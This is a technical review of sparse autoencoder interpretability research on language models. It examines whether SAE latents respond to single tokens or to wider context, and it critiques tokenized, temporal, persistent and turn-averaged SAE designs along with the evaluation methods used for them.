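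Dooms and Wilhelm compared tokenized and ordinary TopK SAEs at layers 5 and 10 of GPT-2 small, but reported the results only in plots. More of the ordinary SAEs' latents needed just the final token of the input. For every length above two tokens, the tokenized SAEs generally had a larger share of latents that needed an ending of that length. In layer 5, all the latents fired at least weakly on short endings, while some in layer 10 needed longer ones. This difference is to be expected, since each additional layer of attention can bring in information from further back.

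They conclude that more latents needing longer context replaced the token latents lost to the lookup table. But the plots show percentages, so when the share of token latents falls, the share of other latents has to rise, even if their number doesn't. Suppose an ordinary SAE has 10,000 usable latents and 40% of them, or 4,000, need more than two tokens. A tokenized SAE with 7,000 usable latents would have only 3,850 of these even if their share rose to 55%. The smaller total is realistic because tokenized SAEs have more dead latents.

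A long ending also doesn't imply a complex latent. One latent in a tokenized SAE fires when the current token has appeared earlier in the text. If the previous occurrence was 60 tokens ago, the test needs an ending of 61 tokens to detect this very simple pattern. Shortening the text also moves the final token closer to the start, which can switch a position-sensitive latent on or off regardless of the words. Dooms and Wilhelm didn't try to separate these effects, here or in their census of GPT-2 small.

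### What remains in a tokenized dictionary

They also labelled the first 25 latents of a tokenized SAE for layer 8 by hand:

| What the latent seems to respond to | Latents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a word | 4 | a word's second token; a single letter in a Polish word |
| Pairs of tokens | 5 | "shown that"; a number followed by "feet" or "meters" |
| Short phrases on a theme | 2 | defence |
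| A word with punctuation nearby | 3 | "If" after a punctuation mark |
| Skip-grams (patterns with a gap that any token can fill) | 2 | "to", any token, "and" |
| Repetition | 2 | a token that has appeared before; a run of short first names |
| The topic of the passage | 1 | film plots |
| Peak activation below 10 | 4 | |
| Unclear | 2 | |

Of the 19 latents with a clear label, 16 respond to something within a few tokens, and only one responds to a topic. The lookup table seems to have replaced single-token latents mostly with latents for slightly longer local patterns. Some labels, such as "site/venue" for one of the pairs, don't make clear whether the latent needs more than the current token.

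The paper presents these latents under the heading "Cherry-Picked Features", although the first 25 are just the lowest-numbered ones. The other 13 were hand-picked for interest, so they show what kinds of latents a tokenized SAE can contain, but not how common each kind is. One of the 13 fires on commas inside parentheses. The current token can't predict that, because a comma is the same token everywhere and the opening parenthesis may be many words back. Others fire on the colon in a time of day, on phrases about credit and banks, and on the full names of famous people, especially politicians. The table evidently didn't remove a latent for "board", "Commission" and "Council", which looks like an ordinary token latent for a group of words.

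### One word, two meanings

Another way to test for context is to keep the word the same and change its meaning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word's meaning is the same in half of the pairs and different in the other half. For example, "space" is where astronauts walk in one sentence and a gap between someone's teeth in another. Each shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small.

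For each sentence, they found the latent that fires most strongly on the shared word. Ideally, this latent would change when the meaning changes and stay the same when it doesn't. They tested three published SAEs:

| SAE | Strongest latent changes when the meaning differs | Strongest latent changes when the meaning is the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 38% | 6% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 32% | 28% |
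| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 30% | 26% |

In all three SAEs, the strongest latent usually stays the same when the meaning changes, as a token latent would. In GPT-2 small, the strongest latent is about six times as likely to change when the meaning changes as when the meaning stays the same, so it clearly responds to meaning in some cases. In the other two models, the two rates differ by only four percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so most of their changes in strongest latent have nothing to do with meaning.

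Minegishi and colleagues point out that an SAE whose strongest latent was chosen at random would score almost 100% in the first column, which makes some of their other findings harder to interpret. In GPT-2 small, the figure for differing meanings rose from about layer 6, and it was higher for the output of an attention sublayer than for the residual stream. They conclude that depth and attention help the model tell meanings apart. That is plausible, since only attention can bring in the surrounding words. But the attention SAE also had a lower F1 score, so its strongest latent may have changed more often even when the meaning was the same.

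Looking only at the strongest latent can also miss differences in meaning. If a "space" latent fires at 10 in both sentences and an astronomy latent fires at 6 in only one, the SAE has distinguished the two meanings, but the test counts them as the same. One JumpReLU SAE that Minegishi and colleagues trained had the same strongest latent in more than 99% of the pairs, regardless of meaning. But about 729 of its latents were active at a time, and any of the weaker ones could have distinguished the meanings.

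Minegishi and colleagues also checked what the strongest latents mean by listing the output tokens that each decoder direction promotes. For "space" in the sense of outer space, the list included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For "space" in the sense of a gap, it included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". So at least some latents represent one meaning of a word, though the paper gives only three such words and acknowledges that the pattern doesn't hold for every sample.

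### "Wait" without backtracking

It is harder to test latents for abstract concepts, because certain words tend to accompany them. When a model works through a problem and changes its mind, it often writes "wait". A latent that fires there might represent backtracking or just the word. Wang and colleagues give two sentences that would distinguish them. "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no backtracking. In the other, someone finds a route blocked and suggests going back to try another, without using the word. (Two ordinary SAEs they tested found under 5% of backtracking once such cues were gone.)

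The insertion experiment of Ma and colleagues, described earlier, is a test of this kind for supposed reasoning latents. They measured the effect of the inserted tokens as

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{inserted}} - \bar{a}_{\text{unchanged}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the latent's average peak activation in a set of passages, and $s$ is the standard deviation. They counted any statistically significant effect of at least 0.2 as evidence that tokens drive the latent, and called an effect of 0.8 or more strong. The table shows how many of the top 100 latents responded, with ranges across layers and two sets of reasoning text. (For Gemma-2-9B, one set yielded only 78 latents.)

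| Model | Any effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

The range of 45% to 90% given earlier excludes the Gemma 2 models, where hardly any latents responded strongly. Even a strong response doesn't show that a latent depends only on the token, because the latent could still fire more on the same token in real reasoning. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, inserting tokens raised the mean activation almost to its level in reasoning text, but the median reached less than half of that level.

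The comparison passages were also left unchanged instead of having unrelated tokens inserted. For about 70% of the latents in that same layer, the most effective method was to put the tokens at the very beginning, where some latents fire more readily anyway. Part of the effect may therefore come from the tokens' position or from disrupting the text.

### What survived the insertion test

Ma and colleagues ran a second test on 248 latents that hadn't responded to inserted tokens, taken from the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what each latent detects, then tried to produce counterexamples to the claim that the latent detects reasoning. It wrote passages without reasoning that should activate the latent, and paraphrased the latent's strongest reasoning examples in ways that should keep it from activating. A passage counted as a counterexample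 if it reached half of the latent's highest activation on the original examples, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the latents qualified as a reasoning latent.

Many of these latents seem to need context, but only a familiar phrase. One in Gemma-3-4B fires on "I" in "First, I need to", both in text about defining a concept and in text about coring an apple. A latent that fires on "I" can't depend on the words after it, so the relevant context must be "First,". Another fires on "to" when it introduces a purpose. A third fires on nouns such as "process", "topic" and "question" even in technical manuals, so the current token may largely predict its activation even though it passed the insertion test.

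The choice of latents also depends heavily on the style of the text. For each layer of the Gemma 3 models, Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 latents from a set of hard mathematics problems with those from a set of general questions. Only 11 to 32 latents appeared in both lists, fewer than one would expect if the latents represented reasoning in general.

But it is doubtful that any latent could have passed the second test. Ma and colleagues didn't try it on a latent already known to represent an abstract concept, so nobody knows how often it would wrongly reject one. Some of the passages that supposedly lack reasoning are step-by-step plans for checking tyres or assembling a bookshelf, which arguably involve reasoning. Some of the paraphrases no longer contain any reasoning. One just states that context helps AI systems to interpret what users want, so a latent for reasoning shouldn't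 activate on it.

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might find cues more easily than reasoning. They write an activation in reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v + b\,g$$

where $v$ is the fixed direction of a cue such as "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $m$ other directions. As in the earlier calculation, the older sparsity penalty takes $\lambda/2$ off the strength along every direction, and the SAE drops whatever is weaker than that. If $a = b = 1$ and $m = 100$, the cue has a strength of 1, while the variation typically has a strength of only 0.1 along each of its directions. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the SAE keeps 72% of the cue's squared length and about 5% of the variation's.

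This result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If a model represented backtracking along one fixed direction, the same SAE would keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The derivation can explain why a search for reasoning latents would find latents for cues, but it can't show whether latents for reasoning itself also exist. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant information may be spread over many latents, or that a latent may respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning.

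### Latents that fire on a tenth of all tokens

Some latents fire too often to respond to just one word. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which they call dense. Even "the" makes up only about 5% of ordinary English text. Some dense latents do respond to a large group of tokens, though.

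In early layers, whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts the activation of many dense latents with an AUROC of about 0.8. A latent that fired on 80% of such words and 20% of all others would have this AUROC. The current token usually determines the part of speech, although a word like "walk" can be a noun or a verb. These latents are therefore close to token latents that cover a very large part of the vocabulary.

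Other dense latents track position, such as the distance from the last full stop, the last paragraph break or the beginning of the text. Their activations depend on earlier tokens, but very little on what those tokens mean. The shortest-ending test could easily misclassify these latents, because shortening the text changes the distance.

Dense latents in the last layers relate more to the next token. One of them promotes tokens that begin with R, which make up 98 of its top 100. Sun and colleagues found 114 latents of this kind in layer 25, of which 21 were dense. The current token alone is a poor predictor of the next token's first letter, so these latents depend on whatever context the model used to make its prediction.

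A pair of latents in layer 12 seems to depend on context even more, because what the pair detects changes from text to text. In one text, one latent fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, they separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues amplified latents from such pairs and had a language model judge which of the two ideas the resulting text was closer to. For this pair, the judgment was undecided in 4% of cases with examples from the same text and in 71% with examples from other texts. An automated interpretability score would presumably be low for these latents, since no single explanation fits them. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the pair has one general meaning that is hard to put into words.

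The dense latents reflect directions in the model's activations rather than an accident of SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' directions from the activations of layer 25 and trained a new SAE, it had almost no dense latents. Removing the same number of other directions didn't have this effect. But they didn't repeat the experiment on a randomized transformer, so the result doesn't show which of these latents depend on what the model learned. The researchers explain less than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

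### Do token latents matter to the output?

Token latents can affect the output even though they need no context. Cho and colleagues found that deleting one usually lowers the model's score, or logit, for the matching token. Across 26,594 latents from six models, the average change was −0.522 for numbers, −0.220 for function words such as "the", and −0.063 for ordinary nouns. All else being equal, these changes lower the odds of the model writing the token by about 41%, 20% and 6%. Deleting the latent changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of the number latents but only 13% of the noun latents.

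In LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs for Llama models, the damage was usually temporary. After deletion, the matching token's rank among the possible outputs returned to within a factor of two of its original value 96% to 98% of the time. The model apparently had the same information elsewhere. One deletion therefore can't establish that a model doesn't need the token's identity, because another latent or the SAE's reconstruction error may also contain it.

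A lower score for the same token after a latent is removed is also weak evidence that the model uses the latent in a computation. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use one table both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. If a latent's decoder direction resembles the embedding of "bank", removing the latent lowers the score for "bank" almost automatically, because the skip connections carry the direction straight to the output. Cho and colleagues found that 89% of the single-token latents identified from activations have a decoder direction that most favours the token they fire on. Comparing these latents with others doesn't solve this problem unless the others also point towards the token being scored.

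The effects in early layers are more informative. Cho and colleagues found that deleting a single-token latent in an early layer disrupts the layers that follow, while deleting one in a late layer changes the output directly. The disruption suggests that later layers use the token's identity as input. A more direct test would be to delete a latent for "Barack" and measure the model's score for "Obama", which it can't predict just by passing the embedding of "Barack" through unchanged.

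## Do other training objectives produce fewer token latents?

An ordinary SAE reconstructs each activation separately, so its training objective doesn't reward latents for staying active through a passage. Adding a lookup table doesn't change this, but several newer designs do, either by rewarding latents that stay steady from one token to the next or by training the SAE on the average activation of a whole passage. In the one census that compares the two approaches, training on averages doubled the share of latents that respond to high-level concepts, while rewarding steadiness didn't change it.

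### Rewarding steadiness

The subject of a text usually stays the same from one word to the next, while the grammar changes constantly. Bhalla and colleagues build this difference into their temporal SAE by reserving 20% of the latents for stable content. (Lubana and colleagues use the same name for another design, which splits each activation into a part that earlier text predicts and a part that is new.)

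The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\,\text{reserved}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\,\text{all}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$$

The first is the reconstruction error with only the reserved latents, and the second is the error with all the latents. The reserved latents therefore have to capture most of the activation by themselves, and the others fill in the rest.

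The contrastive term compares the reserved latents on adjacent tokens. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from many texts. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the reserved latents' activations on the later token of pair $i$, and $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ their activations on the earlier one. With $s$ for cosine similarity, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

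plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles swapped. It is low when the reserved latents are similar on adjacent tokens but different on tokens from other pairs.

Suppose a batch has one pair from an article about finance and one from a recipe. If the reserved latents track the subject perfectly, the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs, and each logarithm contributes about 0.31 to the loss. If every latent fires on just one token, all the similarities are 0 and the contribution is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if the latents never change, because all the similarities are then 1, so the SAE can't lower this term just by keeping the reserved latents constant.

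Bhalla and colleagues ran the exam-question test described earlier on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their probes predicted a question's subject (meaning), which question a token came from (context), and the token's part of speech (syntax). The temporal SAE did significantly better than two ordinary designs on meaning and context, and lost little or nothing on syntax. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves. One of the ordinary designs, a Matryoshka SAE, has the same two reconstruction terms as the temporal SAE, so the improvement over it must come from the contrastive term.

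The result for context is the least surprising, because the contrastive term directly rewards latents that distinguish one text from another, which is almost what the context probe measures. Predicting the subject of a question is a more independent test.

They also varied the method on a smaller model, Pythia-160M. The table shows how much each change affected the accuracy of probes that used five latents.

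| Change to the temporal SAE | Meaning | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Reserve 50% of latents | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Reserve 10% of latents | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Penalise differences within pairs, without the contrast | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Encouraging stability more strongly made it easier to tell which text a token came from and harder to identify its syntax, but barely affected meaning. Contrast with other texts matters more for meaning than the exact number of reserved latents.

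### Sorted or replaced?

Bhalla and colleagues didn't count token latents, and better probing results don't show that a dictionary has fewer of them. They measured how abruptly latents change between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation, with lower scores meaning steadier latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the reserved latents scored 0.10 and the others 0.15. The average for the whole dictionary was 0.13, the same as for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The new objective seems to have separated steady latents from abrupt ones without making the dictionary steadier overall.

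The sorting is also imperfect. Bhalla and colleagues list 30 latents that they used to steer the model. One of them, number 2322, has the explanation "words related to Colorado or colon", which suggests that it responds to the letters "Col". The paper numbers the roughly 3,300 latents reserved for stable content first, so this one presumably belongs to that group. A latent for vaccines, number 10213, falls outside that group.

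The automated interpretability score was 0.83 for the temporal SAE and for both ordinary designs, so it did not reflect the differences in the probing results. Feature absorption didn't improve either, at a rate of 0.24 compared with 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, a small difference given how much the rate varied.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, object that fixing the stable group in advance biases what the SAE learns. Their SAE instead learns how long each latent should last. It reconstructs the activation from a running state $h_j$, which combines the latent's current activation $a_j$ with its own past:

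$$h_j^{(t)} = \rho_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \rho_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

If $\rho_j$ is 0, the latent depends only on the current activation. At 0.9, its state takes about seven tokens to halve after it stops firing, and at 0.99 it takes about 69.

In both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, most latents learned short timescales and behaved like those of an ordinary SAE, while a small fraction learned long ones. Yet probes that used only the slowest latents identified the subject of a text nearly as well as probes that used latents selected with the subject labels.

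This suggests that reserving 20% of the dictionary for stable content reflects the researcher's choice rather than a property of the activations. It doesn't show that the models contain little lasting information, because the SAE's loss favours token latents whatever timescales are available.

### Averaging over a turn

Averaging changes the input as well as the loss. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, take all the activations in one turn of a conversation, such as a chatbot's reply, and train an SAE on their mean:

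$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{\bar{x}} \rVert_2^2$$

where $T$ is the set of token positions in the turn. The mean has as many dimensions as a single activation, so the SAE itself needs no changes.

The invented latents from earlier show why this works against token latents. A token's direction explained 49% of the squared length of its activation and a context direction explained 5%, giving strengths of 0.7 and 0.22. In an average over 200 tokens about finance, the strength of the "mortgage" direction falls to 0.7/200, or 0.0035, if the word appears once. The finance direction stays at 0.22 because it is present throughout. The context direction's squared length therefore goes from a tenth of the token direction's to about 4,000 times as much.

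Der and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 128 on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's activations for chatbot replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized each of 2,000 new replies in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and certainty. It then judged which of two lists of latent explanations described a reply more completely. The turn-averaged SAE's list won 87.9% of its comparisons with four alternative lists from two other SAEs.

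When the judge instead had to pick the right reply out of ten from the explanations alone, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95.0% with an ordinary one. The ordinary SAE's best list used each latent's peak activation, which brings out rare words that identify a reply, so token latents are more useful than turn-averaged ones for this task.

The result for completeness depends on the judge. When Der and colleagues wrote the beginning of Sonnet's answer in a separate check, the turn-averaged SAE's win rate dropped from 83.1% to 49.1%, no better than chance. A smaller Claude model favoured the turn-averaged SAE with or without this change. The turn-averaged SAE also scored slightly higher on a numerical comparison of explanations with summaries (0.663 against 0.647 for the best list from the ordinary SAE). The explanations also came from different prompts. The prompt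 for the ordinary SAE showed marked tokens, which encourages the explainer to describe words.

One example is the incorrect reply "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." One turn-averaged latent has the explanation "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the explanations for the ordinary SAE's latents mention only digits and arithmetic. The averaged latent may respond to the puzzle rather than the mistake, because both examples listed for it are wrong answers to almost the same puzzle. Testing it on correct answers to that puzzle would help show which it responds to.

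Averaging makes it much easier to trace how latents affect one another. In a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, a graph covering four layers would have about 5,000 possible nodes with turn-averaged latents, compared with 128,000 for an ordinary SAE. Der and colleagues checked the strongest connections by adding a latent's direction to every token of a turn. The later latent's activation nearly always rose or fell as predicted. This shows that the model responds to these directions but, as with steering, it doesn't show how much the model relies on them in normal use.

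### A census of high-level latents

Wang and colleagues apply averaging to ordinary text. They take two neighbouring chunks, $A$ and $B$, from a document and run the model on each separately, so that neither chunk's activations contain information from the other. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the mean activations, and $\hat{y}(\mu_A)$ for the SAE's output when its input is $\mu_A$, their two basic designs are:

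$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mean-Chunk}} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cross-Chunk}} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2$$

Mean-Chunk reconstructs its own chunk. Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring chunk $B$ from chunk $A$, so the exact wording of $A$ is useful only if it helps predict $B$. Cross-Chunk also predicts $A$ from $B$ during training, and both designs have an extra term that revives dead latents. A third design, Joint-Chunk, combines the two tasks.

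They trained every SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens, 65,536 latents and an L0 of 128. The chunks ranged from 32 to 512 tokens. For the census, they sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary and showed a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten passages from different documents that strongly activate each latent. A latent counted as high-level if a single semantic or functional concept explained at least six of the passages and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough.

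By this standard, 17.2% of latents in the ordinary BatchTopK SAE were high-level, compared with 34.8% for Mean-Chunk. Each figure has a margin of error of at most about three percentage points, so random sampling of latents can't explain the gap. Joint-Chunk scored between 29.5% and 34.4% in three of its settings.

The temporal SAE scored 16.8%, no better than the ordinary SAE. If its unreserved latents passed at the ordinary SAE's rate, only about 15% of its reserved latents passed. This fits the impression that rewarding steadiness mostly rearranges the dictionary, though Wang and colleagues trained their own version, and different settings might do better.

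The census is also biased towards averaging, because the judge reads whole 128-token passages and isn't shown where in them a latent fired. If a latent responds to a single sentence in which someone changes their mind, the judge has to find that common element in ten otherwise unrelated passages. A Mean-Chunk latent responds to the passage as a whole, which is what the judge reads. Some latents of the ordinary SAE may therefore have failed because their concept takes up too little of the passage.

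The census also doesn't measure how many token latents disappeared. Nearly two thirds of Mean-Chunk latents still failed, and the published figures don't separate latents that track surface patterns from those with no clear pattern. Strictly speaking, a Mean-Chunk latent can't fire on a token, because its input is a whole chunk. The closest equivalent to a token latent would be one that responds whenever a chunk uses a certain word often.

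### Finding related text and changes of plan

Cross-Chunk did best at finding related passages that use different words. The task was to find, among 749 candidates, a chunk from the same document as a given chunk, where the two shared at most 10% of their combined vocabulary. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level designs. But Cross-Chunk is trained to predict one chunk of a document from another, so this test is close to its training task.

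The backtracking test is further from what any of the SAEs trained on. Wang and colleagues had a language model write passages in which someone revises a plan, and selected the latent in each SAE that best distinguished these passages from other text. They had the passages rewritten without "wait" and similar cues. The Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the latents from the ordinary and temporal SAEs detected under 5%. Each latent's threshold allowed it to fire on up to 5% of ordinary documents, so those latents may not have been detecting backtracking at all. On the original passages, the temporal SAE did best across the five kinds of reasoning tested.

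The comparison disadvantages the token-level SAEs relative to Mean-Chunk, because the rewriting also removed the words their latents had fired on. A second set of passages kept those words but contained no reasoning, much like the insertion tests described earlier. Wang and colleagues average the detection rate on the first set with the rejection rate on the second, across all five kinds of reasoning. A detector that ignored the text would score 50%. The ordinary SAE scored 46.6%, the temporal SAE 25.9%, and Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0% in three settings. The low scores show that the selected latents depend on their cue words, but another latent or a combination of latents in those dictionaries might still detect the reasoning.

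### What averaging discards

An average over a turn contains almost no information about individual tokens. When Der and colleagues used their turn-averaged SAE to reconstruct single activations, its normalised error was 1.799, compared with 0.162 for the ordinary SAE. An SAE that always returned zeros would score 1.

This matters most for brief events. If one 20-token sentence in a 400-token reply reveals that a chatbot is lying, a direction present only in that sentence keeps 5% of its strength in the average. Der and colleagues also point out that models may concentrate information at certain positions, such as a full stop or the last token of a name. Averaging gives these positions the same weight as all others.

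The nested SAE combines both objectives by training half of its latents to reconstruct the average and the full set to reconstruct each token's activation. Its error on single tokens was 0.167, almost as low as the ordinary SAE's, and its error on averages was 0.116, compared with 0.097 for the version trained only to reconstruct averages. Despite this good reconstruction, its explanations won only 31.5% of the completeness comparisons.

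All these objectives assume that the content worth finding lasts for a while. This is true of a text's subject or tone, but a model's change of plan is brief without being superficial. A language, a page layout or a run of computer code can also last for hundreds of tokens without involving any abstract concept.

### The missing control

Bhalla and colleagues, Der and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all trained their SAEs on activations from trained models. None of the three papers reports a test on a randomized transformer, so it is unknown how many of the new high-level latents depend on what the model learned.

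The randomized-transformer control is especially important for methods that average activations. Averaging a randomized transformer's activations gives something close to word counts, which is probably how the classifiers of Karvonen and colleagues reached 84% accuracy on such a model. Topic models such as latent Dirichlet allocation, which Bhalla and colleagues cite, find the subjects of documents from word counts alone.

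An SAE trained on such averages could learn that "mortgage", "bank" and "rates" often occur together, and assign one latent to all three. That latent would probably count as high-level in the census, even if the transformer had learned nothing about finance. The Cross-Chunk objective encourages such associations even more, because the words in one chunk help predict those in the next. The worry with ordinary SAEs is that a latent reflects only the current token, whereas a latent from an averaged SAE may reflect associations that the SAE learned from the text and the transformer never learned.

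Backtracking without cue words should be harder to detect from word counts than a subject like finance. If a Mean-Chunk SAE trained on a randomized Qwen model detected far fewer than 66% of the rewritten passages, that would be good evidence that the original latent depends on something the model learned.
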